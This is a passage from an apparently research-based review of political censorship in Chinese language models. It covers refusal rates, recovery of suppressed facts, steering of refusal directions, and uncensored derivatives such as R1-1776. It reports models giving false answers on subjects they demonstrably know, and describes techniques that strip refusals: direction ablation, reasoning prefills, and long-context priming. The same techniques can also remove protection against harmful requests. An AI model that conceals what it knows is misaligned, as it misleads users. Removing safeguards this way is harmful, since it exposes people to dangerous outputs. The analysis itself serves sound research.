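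Two studies that gave the same test to successive Qwen models found that refusals became less common and slanted answers more common. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked models about subjects such as Tiananmen and paired each question with one about a similar subject in another country, such as the shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in Ohio. By Qwen3.5, refusals had fallen from 25 percent to zero, while scores for steering towards the official account were at their highest. A single AI judge gave those scores on small sets of questions, and Frank treats them as rough rankings. Yang and colleagues found the same trend across four generations of Qwen's image models, although the later models were also slightly larger and the newest had a different design.

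A gradual change in web text is an unlikely cause of this pattern, since training on more news articles would probably not make a model stop apologising. Companies have a reason to make the change themselves, because a model must answer at least 95 percent of the questions in the official test, including some on Chinese politics. But a more capable model may also be better at giving approved answers without special training, and Alibaba has not disclosed enough about its training to show which explanation is correct.

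### Before and after post-training

A more direct approach is to compare a base model with the assistant that the same company made from it. Bladon and Bent did this for disputes between countries, and found that Qwen 2.5's base model was neutral towards China while the assistant strongly favoured it. The assistant's preference was weaker in Chinese (odds of about 7:1) than in English (about 18:1), whereas a preference absorbed from Chinese text should be stronger in Chinese. Telling the assistant to be neutral reduced the odds from about 22:1 to 4:1 on one version of the question. When Bladon and Bent replaced real countries with invented ones, Qwen favoured "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, and was hardest on "Bretherland".

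No other Chinese assistant in the study clearly favoured China. Baichuan 2 and Zhipu's GLM-4 moved in that direction but finished close to neutral, and Yi moved slightly the other way. If the same rules or the same Chinese web automatically produced the preference, the four companies' models should have been more alike.

Bladon and Bent left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, so they measured sympathy for China rather than censorship. They cannot say whether Alibaba meant post-training to move Qwen 2.5 towards China in foreign disputes or whether this was a side effect of training for something else. A side effect is quite possible, because post-training also changed the model's position on American politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the base model was near the American political centre and the assistant was close to strong Democrats.

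In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for signs of censorship without reading any answers. They trained a reference model to copy the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 on ordinary user requests, then measured how much the two models' activity differed on 518 groups of new prompts. The difference was four to five standard deviations larger for prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects than for ordinary ones. For an early DeepSeek model, it was less than two standard deviations larger. A comparison of Llama 2's base model and assistant showed no such peak on Chinese subjects.

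Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the difference in Qwen comes from post-training, but say their method cannot show whether it was intentional. The signal was also much weaker than in models that researchers had deliberately given a hidden behaviour.

### What developers and regulators have disclosed

Alibaba's documents show that it treats politics as a safety matter. In September 2025 it released Qwen3Guard, a model that checks questions and answers for unsafe content. The instructions printed in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) include "Politically Sensitive Topics" among the unsafe categories. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists all nine categories, which also include violence, sexual content, self-harm and copyright violation.

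Qwen3Guard's political category also flags harmless conversation. *TWGuard* (2026) tested the model on prompts from Taiwan and found 21 false alarms, 18 of which involved politics. Many of these were general remarks about public figures. A developer could use such a model to filter a chatbot, select training examples or score answers during reinforcement learning. The category shows that Alibaba deliberately built a tool to detect political content, but not that it used the tool to train Qwen.

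China's internet regulator has described changes to both training data and filters. Between April and July 2025 it ran a campaign against the misuse of AI, and Pan and Xu quote its report on the results in Beijing. According to the report, BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and set strict standards for collecting web pages, while companies including 360 improved the models they use to block politically sensitive and pornographic content. The report does not specify which sources BaiChuan dropped, and some may have been illegal for reasons unrelated to politics. If some were political and a later BaiChuan model lacks information about a banned protest, that gap will have come from its training text, but only because the company removed the information under pressure from the state.

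## What censored models still know, and how the suppression works inside them

A model cannot describe a protest that was missing from its training data. But if the pretraining data covered the protest and later training taught the model to avoid the subject, the facts are still in its parameters. Researchers can partly tell these cases apart by trying to elicit the facts without supplying them.

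### Recovering facts from Qwen3

Casademunt and colleagues tried this in March 2026. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on twelve subjects, including the Great Leap Forward, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and they kept the 100 with the least accurate answers, ten for tuning their methods and 90 for the test. They scored a refusal halfway between a false answer and a correct one, so questions that Qwen3 answered falsely were more likely to be kept than questions it refused.

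The researchers took the facts from GPT-4.1 mini, which answers freely on these subjects. They had it answer each question 20 times, split the answers into single facts, and kept those that appeared at least three times and passed a check by a Google model. This left more than 1,500 facts. For a question about how people in China remember the Tiananmen protests, the list included candles, the "Goddess of Democracy" and the image of the man in front of the tanks.

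Each censored model then answered every question ten times. A fact counted as disclosed if the ten answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that also accepts images, disclosed 26 percent of the facts, contradicted 44 percent and never mentioned the rest.

The researchers next trained this model on general examples of honesty, in which an assistant either admitted that its previous answer had been deceptive or answered truthfully despite an instruction to deceive. None of the examples dealt with the censored subjects, yet the model's answers now included 73 percent of the facts and contradicted 20 percent.

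Those examples could not have taught the model anything about Tiananmen, so it must have learned the facts earlier. It might have guessed that mourners light candles, but it is unlikely to have guessed that the protesters had a Goddess of Democracy statue. The facts probably did not come from a Western teacher model either, since examples written by censored models generally worked better than those written by Western ones.

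Honesty training made less difference to Qwen3-32B, which disclosed 69 percent of the facts without any help and 77 percent after the training. It often gave a false answer on one attempt and a correct one on the next, so it almost certainly had the knowledge.

Casademunt and colleagues also tested three much larger models, which were too big for them to retrain, so they used two methods that change only the text a model reads. One put truthful answers to unrelated questions earlier in the conversation. The other had the model continue a written transcript instead of replying as the assistant. The table shows the share of facts disclosed over ten answers.

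| Model | Ordinary question | After unrelated truthful answers | Continuing a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 92.0% | 86.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 87.4% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 67.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, the source of the facts | 97.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

With the first method, R1 mentioned all but 4.4 percent of the facts in at least one of its ten answers. If DeepSeek filtered its pretraining text for politics, the filter removed almost none of this material. But the researchers had asked for questions about the best-known aspects of each subject, and kept only facts that GPT-4.1 mini mentioned repeatedly. The result therefore doesn't rule out gaps in R1's knowledge of lesser-known events, such as a village protest if censors erased all mention of it within an hour.

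The methods may work by weakening the censorship rather than making the model more honest. Filling the conversation with random exchanges that had nothing to do with truthfulness also produced more honest answers. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that models may lose some of their censorship training in longer conversations. R1's reasoning often mentioned that the user was asking various factual questions, and the model then answered the sensitive one too.

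No method removed every falsehood. After honesty training, more than a third of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers still contradicted at least one of the facts. With the best method, R1's rate was 5.6 percent, close to GPT-4.1 mini's 3.9 percent.

Removing refusals did not reliably make answers more truthful. Casademunt and colleagues tested versions of both Qwen3 models that other developers had altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. The altered Qwen3-VL-8B refused 0.6 percent of the political questions, down from 17.6 percent, but the share of its answers containing a falsehood rose from 45 to 58 percent. In the altered Qwen3-32B, that share fell from 37 to 23 percent. Someone who measures only an uncensored model's refusals could therefore miss an increase in false answers.

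### Judging their own false answers

If Qwen3 had never learned what happened in 1989, it would have nothing to check a false account against. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen3 model its own earlier answers, presented as another model's work, and asked it to judge whether they were accurate. They measured success by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of false answers that the model flags and the share of true answers that it passes. Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9 percent of the false answers and wrongly flagged 8.3 percent of the true ones, so its balanced accuracy was

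(80.9 + 91.7) / 2 = 86.3 percent.

Guessing would give 50 percent, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 91.8 percent on the same answers. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 83.2 percent, against 96.3 for GPT-4.1 mini.

A model might do this without knowing the facts if it treats the phrases of official statements as a sign of unreliability. Another test makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its words, on pairs of identical statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. The user had told the model to be accurate in one copy and inaccurate in the other. Since the statements were the same, the probe could not learn to recognise political phrasing. It still separated the models' true and false political answers with a balanced accuracy of 71 percent for Qwen3-32B and 83 percent for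 Qwen3-VL-8B.

Asking a model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate worked less well. Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy fell to 75 percent. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 34 percent, worse than guessing, because it said it had been inaccurate after about half of its truthful answers but only a fifth of its false ones. The figure for truthful answers is uncertain because the model gave few of them. The model was much better at spotting these errors when they were attributed to another model, so its training may have affected how it describes its own conduct as well as what it tells people about China.

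### Answers without reasoning

Censorship in R1 and the models trained on its outputs often shows up as empty reasoning, which Rager and colleagues call thought suppression. They collected 300 responses from a 70B Llama model trained on R1's outputs, half of them refusals. Thought suppression occurred in 96 percent of the refusals, but only 60 percent of the responses that showed it were refusals. That works out to about 144 refusals and 96 other answers.

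Some of those other answers were harmless replies of three sentences or fewer, while others were longer and followed the Communist Party's position. An empty reasoning section is therefore a poor predictor of refusal, though it may be a good sign that the model is giving a memorised reply.

Skipping the reasoning does not by itself make the model refuse. When Rager and colleagues made the model answer 100 harmless questions without reasoning, it refused only three, one of them about types of tea and their origins. They also compared the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" as its next word. The gap between the scores was 3.4 times as large without reasoning as with it, which they interpret as a push towards refusal. This holds only if "Sorry" already scored higher after normal reasoning, which the ratio alone does not show. If "Okay" scored higher, a larger gap would mean the opposite.

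Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, measured how often three of the R1-Distill Qwen models skipped their reasoning on 1,455 prompts about subjects sensitive in China and on 513 requests for harmful help.

| R1-Distill model | Political: no reasoning | Political: refused | Harmful: no reasoning | Harmful: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 59.8% | 25.0% | 2.0% | 6.6% |
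| Qwen 7B | 75.3% | 32.4% | 5.1% | 23.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 74.8% | 43.6% | 2.9% | 25.7% |

On 500 harmless requests, the models skipped their reasoning at most 3 percent of the time. They usually reasoned before refusing a harmful request but almost always skipped the reasoning when they refused a political one. In one example of a harmful request, the reasoning mentioned a possible breach of guidelines. The models must have learned these two ways of refusing from different examples, which is further evidence that DeepSeek treated political subjects separately from ordinary safety in post-training.

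These refusal rates are far higher than those in Naseh and colleagues' *R1dacted*, which found that the same family of models censored at most 0.3 percent of 10,030 questions. The questions explain part of the difference, since most of Cyberey and Evans's political prompts probably came from the collection that Naseh and colleagues had rejected because an OpenAI model refused to answer most of its questions. But the R1-Distill models rarely skipped their reasoning on plainly harmful requests, so ordinary safety training cannot explain why they skipped it on most of the political prompts.

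The prompt format may explain the rest. Whether an R1 model reasons depends on the first thing it writes in its reasoning section, and a single line break can change whether it does. DeepSeek noticed that its models sometimes skip this section and recommends a format that makes them reason. If Naseh and colleagues used that format for the smaller models, their test could not have detected thought suppression, and the R1-Distill models may have inherited much more of R1's censorship than the 0.3 percent figure suggests.

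Making R1 reason undid most of its censorship, but Qwen3 models can reason about the same censored subjects and still give false answers. Casademunt and colleagues found that turning reasoning on made no significant difference to how honest the Qwen3 models were.

### What R1 reasoned and what it answered

When R1 does reason about a sensitive subject, its final answer may leave out what the reasoning discussed. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* looked for such omissions on 646 topics from news articles that Chinese censors had suppressed. The researchers used DeepSeek's service in February and March 2025 to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on each topic. They also asked about 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and the blockage of the Suez Canal.

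R1 gave no answer at all on 12 of the 646 topics. DeepSeek's service returned an error message for four of them and a blank response for eight. On the others, R1's reasoning contained at least one word from the name of the topic. The researchers scored each final answer by

relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning).

For 72 topics, about 11 percent, the answer contained none of the topic's words and so scored zero. None of the 20 comparison topics scored zero. Zero scores were more common for specific events than for broad issues, and most common for topics about the legal system, politics and history. No topics in technology or the environment scored zero. Most of the 72 answers concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action.

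In these cases, the suppression took effect after the reasoning, but it may have come from a filter on DeepSeek's servers rather than from the model's weights. The audit is also weak evidence that R1 knew about the topics. The researchers named each topic in the question, so its words would appear in the reasoning even if R1 knew nothing else about it.

A second part of the audit is harder to interpret. The researchers gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 as a new prompt, treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given, and compared its wording with R1's actual answer. R1's answers left out "government" on 66 of the broader topics and "transparency" on 52 of the specific events. They used "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3's replies, and both words are among the 500 most common in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper. The researchers see signs of propaganda in this.

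However, the words most often missing from R1's answers included "review", "objective", "dimension", "suggestion" and "improve", which someone might use when commenting on a draft essay. V3 received a long passage of reasoning without the original question, so it may have reviewed the passage instead. If so, much of the difference in wording comes from the two models doing different tasks. The 72 answers that dropped their topic are better evidence of suppression because they do not depend on this comparison.

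### Directions that control refusal

Other researchers have looked for the suppression in the models' internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its activations. In Qwen3-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. To find where a behaviour such as refusal shows up, researchers average the activations for requests that the model refuses, do the same for requests that it answers, and subtract:

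v = (average activations before refusals) − (average activations before answers).

The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations. How far a new request's activations lie along v indicates how likely the model is to refuse. Researchers can also "steer" the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations, or subtracting one, as it writes. If the answers change, the direction has some causal influence on the behaviour.

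Cyberey and Evans found a direction of this kind in eight chat models, using harmful and harmless requests. Subtracting it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's probability of refusing harmful requests from 91 to 6 percent, and adding it made the model refuse almost every harmless one. The direction thus controls refusal in general, and using it to remove political censorship would also remove much of the protection against dangerous requests.

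Cyberey and Evans then looked for a separate direction for thought suppression in the 7B R1-Distill Qwen model, based on the difference between how likely it was to skip its reasoning and how likely it was to start it. Political questions lay furthest along this direction, followed by harmful and then harmless ones. When they subtracted this direction, the model reasoned normally and could list reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China, including political suppression. They give examples of the changed answers but no counts, and do not report whether this second direction also affected refusals of harmful requests.

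One of those examples shows how hard steered answers are to interpret. Asked about Taiwan, the unsteered model defended the claim that Taiwan belongs to China. With moderate steering, it called the matter complex. With the strongest steering, it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation. All three answers came from the same parameters, so there is little reason to treat the last as the model's real opinion. Steered answers are better evidence of what the model knows when they contain facts it could not have made up.

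### Separating political from ordinary refusals

Cyberey and Evans's first direction affected all refusals. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (*Refusal Steering*, 2025) tried to change only the political ones. They work for Multiverse Computing, which modifies AI models. They derived their steering vector from a wider mix of requests, including mathematics, programming and ordinary conversation. They also counted answers that changed the subject or recited the government's view as refusals, using an OpenAI model to classify them. The table shows the share of requests refused before and after steering.

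| Model | Political: before | Political: after | Harmful: before | Harmful: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B, reasoning | 92% | 24% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 81% | 35% | 98% | 78% |
| Qwen3 4B, standard | 89% | 33% | 99% | 55% |

In the largest model, political refusals fell by about three-quarters and ordinary ones did not change. García-Ferrero and colleagues count a drop to 24 percent as complete removal, because some of the 340 political prompts called for insurrection or other acts that a model might refuse anyway. They think the large model represents different kinds of refusal separately, while the small ones represent them all in much the same way.

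The table shows the best of eight versions that García-Ferrero and colleagues tried on the large model. In the other seven, refusals of harmful requests fell to between 81 and 92 percent. So the two kinds of refusal can be separated in that model, but most attempts weakened both. The best version also lowered the model's score on an engineering exam from 77 to 68 percent. The study did not check whether the new political answers were true.

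Frank compared the two kinds of refusal more directly by measuring the cosine of the angle between a direction for politically sensitive questions and one for harmful requests. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. It stayed below about 0.1 in Qwen3-8B, the 7B R1-Distill model and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. In Zhipu's GLM-4 it reached 0.93 in the early layers, but only 0.16 with a wider range of political questions.

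Frank also tested whether removing the political direction would produce accurate answers, and concludes that it did in three of four models. Across those three, however, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell from six to four. The models had already answered most of the questions without steering.

In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the refusals disappeared but the answers became nonsense. Only 1 percent were accurate, and 39 percent described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B stores its knowledge of these events together with the signal that suppresses it. But Frank had subtracted between two and twenty times the amount needed to cancel the political direction, which could confuse a model however it stores its knowledge. Casademunt and colleagues recovered accurate facts from other Qwen3 models with gentler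 methods, which also weakens Frank's explanation.

Frank's work shows that a probe's high accuracy can be misleading. A probe perfectly separated politically sensitive questions from others in all nine models, but it separated food from technology just as well. It could even learn randomly assigned labels, because it had thousands of numbers to work with and only 48 examples. Frank therefore trained probes on five sensitive subjects and tested them on a sixth, and they were right at least 94 percent of the time on average. This was also true of Microsoft's model. A model can thus distinguish subjects that are sensitive in China without censoring them. Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model, also represented these subjects distinctly but refused none of the English questions.

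Censored models differ from uncensored ones in how they respond once they have recognised the subject. GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. When Frank asked in Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship.

*How Alignment Routes* (2026) traces how Qwen3-8B refuses. Around its 15th and 16th layers, the model forms a signal that it has detected sensitive content. One small component, which the paper calls a gate, passes the signal on, and others amplify it until the model refuses. The experiments cover both political censorship and harmful requests. The full analysis found the same arrangement in Microsoft's Phi and Google's Gemma, so Chinese developers don't appear to have built a special mechanism for censorship. Post-training could have connected political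 subjects to the kind of mechanism that other companies' models use for safety.

### A feature for the party line

The direction-finding studies began with a list of sensitive questions, so they could find only what the researchers were looking for. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared whole models without such a list. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns to describe the activations of two models with one set of features, each of which is a recurring pattern such as a subject or a tone. Their version reserves some features for each model. It approximates the activations x of model A as

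x ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ, summed over the features shared by both models and those reserved for A,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i in the current text and dᵢ is its direction in model A. Only a small number of features are active at once. A pattern that helps describe Qwen but not Llama should therefore end up among Qwen's reserved features.

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, using ordinary web pages and conversations. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party among those reserved for Qwen. Without steering, Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen Square. It answered with something like propaganda when they strengthened the feature, and more truthfully when they weakened it. Claude's ratings on 30 prompts showed the same pattern. Steering Llama with an equivalent of the feature had almost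 no effect.

Strengthening the feature also made Qwen bring up the party in answers about other countries, much as Chinese models did when CEIAS asked them about Estonia and Australia. There were also narrower features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and accusations that China traps poorer countries in debt. Llama had its own reserved feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.

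The main party feature appeared every time the researchers repeated the training, but the narrower ones sometimes did not. Most reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers found the political ones by searching the features' descriptions for anything concerning, guided by earlier studies of censorship.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar party feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which they compared with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Strengthening it again produced propaganda, and weakening it removed the censorship. This doesn't independently confirm the earlier finding, because DeepSeek made that model from Alibaba's pretrained Qwen3-8B. The feature could have come from Alibaba's pretraining text, or each company could have added it in post-training. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about its origin. In early trials, their method worked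 poorly for comparing a base model with its finished version, which is the comparison that would help most in tracing the feature's origin.

The researchers' main results do not show whether changing the party feature affected ordinary refusals. They also found a separate feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they weakened it, the model stopped refusing but usually made up the text instead of reciting it correctly. Removing a refusal does not give a model knowledge it lacks, so a censored model that gives accurate details about Tiananmen after such a change must have learned them beforehand.

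## What R1-1776 and later uncensored versions changed

Several companies have retrained or edited Chinese models to remove their censorship permanently, and published the results. The first well-known example was R1-1776, named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. According to TestingCatalog's *perplexity ai unlocks r1 1776 for developers with open source release*, the American search company Perplexity announced it on 18 February 2025, about a month after DeepSeek released R1.

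Uncensored versions also help test how closely the censorship was tied to a model's other behaviour. If further training removes the censorship without changing other behaviour, the censorship was probably a fairly separate addition. If the model's other opinions change too, either they were more closely connected to the censorship or the new training added new opinions.

### How Perplexity retrained R1

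Perplexity presented the censorship as a practical fault. When its researchers asked R1 how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 defended China's claim to Taiwan and made no forecast. eWeek reports that R1-1776 answered with a financial analysis that included the risk of Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks against American firms.

To build the training set, human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity used the list to develop a classifier that recognises sensitive text in several languages, then ran it on users' questions. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes Perplexity as saying it kept only questions that triggered the classifier with high confidence and whose users had given explicit permission. This produced 40,000 prompts. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI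 removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes them as prompts that had triggered censored responses, but Perplexity's account mentions only the classifier, so R1 may have answered some of them normally.

Each prompt then needed a good answer, preceded by reasoning. Perplexity said that finding these was one of its biggest challenges, and The Decoder notes that the company has not disclosed where they came from. If an American model wrote them, Perplexity was distilling that model into R1, which could have picked up its opinions as well as facts. If R1 wrote them after some prompting, the training mostly taught it to state facts it had already learned. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes the last step as fine-tuning on these questions and answers.

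Perplexity tested the model on a multilingual set of more than 1,000 examples, according to *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely a model was to evade a question or give an "overly sanitized" answer. Because these criteria don't measure accuracy, a confident false answer could pass.

The company also reports that R1-1776 matched R1 on several mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, and concludes that the retraining did not affect the model's core reasoning. But Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the page for a rival version of R1, reports that R1-1776 did significantly worse than R1 on a Chinese-language test of school mathematics.

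### No refusals, but more mistakes

Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions, all of which R1 censors, to R1-1776 through Perplexity's API, and it censored none of them. Their own method, which makes the original R1 reason by supplying its first few words, left 215 questions censored. On 202 of those, R1 reasoned about the question but then declined to answer. Retraining therefore reduced refusals and template answers more than the prompting method did, although the prompting method requires no further training.

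The comparison came out differently for accuracy. Naseh and colleagues took 600 of the questions and paired R1-1776's answers with those that the original R1 gave once it had started reasoning. GPT-4.1 judged R1-1776's answer the more accurate in 41.8 percent of the pairs, and o3, another OpenAI model, did so in 37.5 percent. If the judges had been choosing at random, GPT-4.1 would have picked R1-1776 about 300 times, with a standard deviation of

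√(600 · 0.5 · 0.5) ≈ 12.

It picked R1-1776 251 times, about four standard deviations fewer, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A consistent preference for the style of R1's answers could still explain part of it. The judges also had to choose one answer from each pair, so the figures do not show how many answers from either model contained errors.

One of the pairs concerned the dissident Qin Yongmin. R1-1776 described him as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 flagged both claims as false. Qin signed the charter but did not write it, and his activism began with the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s. The original R1, which Perplexity modified to make R1-1776, gave his background correctly. R1-1776 seems to have built a typical dissident's biography from details of better-known dissidents'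 lives.

The retraining may have encouraged this kind of error. A model trained on 40,000 full answers to sensitive questions also learns to answer such questions fully, even when it knows little about the person involved. Errors in Perplexity's undisclosed answers could have had the same effect. Naseh and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Naseh and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 judge whether R1's or R1-1776's answers were closer to those of o3-mini-high, which they treat as relatively unbiased on China. It chose the original R1's in 69.8 percent of cases, which they take as a sign that R1-1776 may still be biased. An American model is a questionable standard of neutrality, and invented details would make answers less alike even without bias. But the result counts against the idea that Perplexity simply gave R1 the views of an American assistant, since R1-1776's answers should then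 have been closer to o3-mini-high's.

### Refusals that returned in a compressed copy

A test with a fixed list of questions cannot reveal a refusal on a subject nobody thought to include, so Rager and colleagues designed a search for refused topics that starts from a single phrase, "a sensitive topic". They ask the model about it and supply the opening of its reasoning, such as a statement that it remembers the full list of forbidden topics. The model continues the list, and the program keeps the first ten entries and discards any it already has.

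For each new entry, the model writes six requests for help on that subject, then tries to answer them without being given an opening for its answers. If it refuses at least half the time, the program records the subject as refused and starts another round from it to find more refused subjects.

To check the method, Rager and colleagues used Tulu 3, an open model whose developers had published its safety training data. The data cover 36 kinds of request that the model should decline. The search found 30 of them, according to the paper's category breakdown (its abstract gives 31), and asking the model what it refuses found 28. The search was far more useful on the 70B Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, because asking that model revealed none of its political subjects.

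Perplexity had also retrained this smaller model, and Rager and colleagues searched two copies of the result for subjects they would refuse. One copy stored each parameter in 16 bits and the other in 8, a form of compression called quantization that makes a model cheaper to run. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive subjects that the 16-bit copy did not, including human rights, the COVID-19 pandemic, and Taiwan and Tibet. When the researchers asked both copies to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit copy described the protests and the crackdown, while the 8-bit copy left its reasoning empty and gave DeepSeek's stock apology.

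In its simplest form, 8-bit quantization replaces each parameter w with

w_q = Δ · round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 127,

and max|w| is the largest parameter in the same group, ignoring signs. Suppose that Δ is 0.01 and that retraining raised a parameter from 0.302 to 0.304. Both round to 0.30, so the change disappears. Had it gone from 0.304 to 0.306, the rounded values would be 0.30 and 0.31, and the change would be five times too large. Over many parameters, a change of 0.002 vanishes about four times in five and is five times too large in the remaining cases. The total comes out roughly right, but every parameter also has a rounding error of up to 0.005, more than twice what the retraining added. A behaviour that depends on many small adjustments could get lost in that noise, though Rager and colleagues did not test whether this is what happened.

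Whatever the mechanism, rounding could not have created DeepSeek's apology from nothing, so the apology and the empty reasoning before it must still have been in the parameters after Perplexity's retraining. In this model at least, the retraining seems to have suppressed the learned refusals without erasing them, as one might expect from a method that only adds examples of good answers. Rager and colleagues did not run the search on the full 671-billion-parameter R1-1776, which Perplexity made from R1 itself.

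Some of Perplexity's customers also received censored answers. Rager and colleagues saw similar refusals from the company's API, and a Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API was running a quantized version of the model, whereas the company had evaluated an unquantized one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship through the API, presumably because they tested it after the fix or reached a different version.

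The problem matters beyond Perplexity's own service. The parameters of the full R1-1776 take up about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits, so people with modest hardware have to use a compressed, or quantized, copy. The model's Hugging Face page listed 12 quantized versions, and Perplexity's tests do not show how any of them behaves.

### Later versions and who measured them

Microsoft released its own version of R1, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). It trained the model on about 350,000 multilingual examples about subjects with reported biases, plus 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3's public data. According to Microsoft's Azure catalogue entry, also titled *MAI-DS-R1*, R1 itself wrote the reasoning and answers for both sets, so in this case the teacher is known to be the censored model. Microsoft's staff still chose the questions and could have filtered the answers, but no American model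 supplied the wording.

Microsoft tested MAI-DS-R1 and R1-1776 on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages about subjects that R1 blocks. Its page reports that both models were 99.3 percent "blocked", evidently a slip for "unblocked". By that count, R1-1776 failed on about 23 prompts. Naseh and colleagues found no failures in three times as many questions, but only in English. MAI-DS-R1 did better in Microsoft's scoring of how well the answers fitted the questions. In a test of 320 harmful requests, it resisted better than both R1-1776 and the original R1. The model has attracted little use, and no provider on the OpenRouter marketplace has served it since 12 December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*.

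Later efforts have focused on Alibaba's models. On 31 October 2026, Interpretic AI published a modified version of Qwen3.8-27B, describing the change only as a "targeted weight edit". *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), a Chinese-language article from anoni.net, reports that Interpretic tested the model in Chinese on Pan and Xu's published questions, 113 of which count as politically sensitive. Another language model judged whether each answer was censored. Interpretic does not name the judging model or mention any human checks.

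Hirundo gave Qwen3-Coder extra training meant to remove a particular behaviour while keeping its other abilities, a method it calls behavioural unlearning. The main security gaps closed, but a further comparison still showed a significant gap between apps for the American defence contractor and apps for neutral customers. Hirundo thinks the effect had shifted from the customer's country to the type of organisation.

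In November 2026 the American company Nous Research released Arete-27B, also made from Qwen3.8-27B. The Turkish technology site Webrazzi described it in a headline as a Qwen model retrained with Western values (*Nous Research'ün Batılı değerlerle yeniden eğittiği Çin merkezli Qwen modeli*, 2026).

| Modified model | Made from | What the maker counted | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DS-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Prompts still blocked, in 11 languages | 100% (by selection) | 0.7% |
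| Interpretic's version | Qwen3.8-27B | Censored answers to 113 questions in Chinese | 86.7% (98) | 3.5% (4) |
| Hirundo's version | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Censored, slanted or propagandistic answers to 500 questions | 46.6% | 4.0% |
| Arete-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Answers that adopt the Chinese government's line | 22% | Under 1% |

Interpretic and Nous started from the same model, but Interpretic counted 87 percent of the model's original answers as censored, while Nous counted 22 percent as following the official line. They asked different questions and looked for different faults. Interpretic's choice of language probably also raised its figure. SpeechMap, a public research project cited in the anoni.net article, found in May 2025 that the Qwen3 models censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese, but also in English and, only in some cases, in Finnish. The size of a reported improvement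 therefore depends heavily on the maker's choice of test.

In another case, retraining the same model had little effect. *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA* documents a small add-on trained on examples that had already worked on Qwen3.6, which passed all 18 questions about subjects sensitive to the party after training. Qwen3.8 passed ten before training and 12 afterwards, no better than with the add-on made for Qwen3.6. It still failed on the Tiananmen crackdown, Hong Kong's security law and Zhao Ziyang, the party leader who lost his post in 1989. Alibaba may have trained its handling of these subjects more firmly into the newer model, or the old training method may have suited that model badly. Interpretic reported a much larger change in the same model, which suggests that the method matters, if its figures are right.

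All four figures for the modified models come from the companies that made them. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, the English version of anoni.net's article, found no third-party replication of Hirundo's or Interpretic's results, though Interpretic's model was only one day old at the time. R1-1776 has had the most outside scrutiny. Naseh and colleagues, Rager and colleagues, and Microsoft each found a weakness that Perplexity's own tests had missed. The newer versions may well have similar weaknesses.

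### Restored facts or an American line

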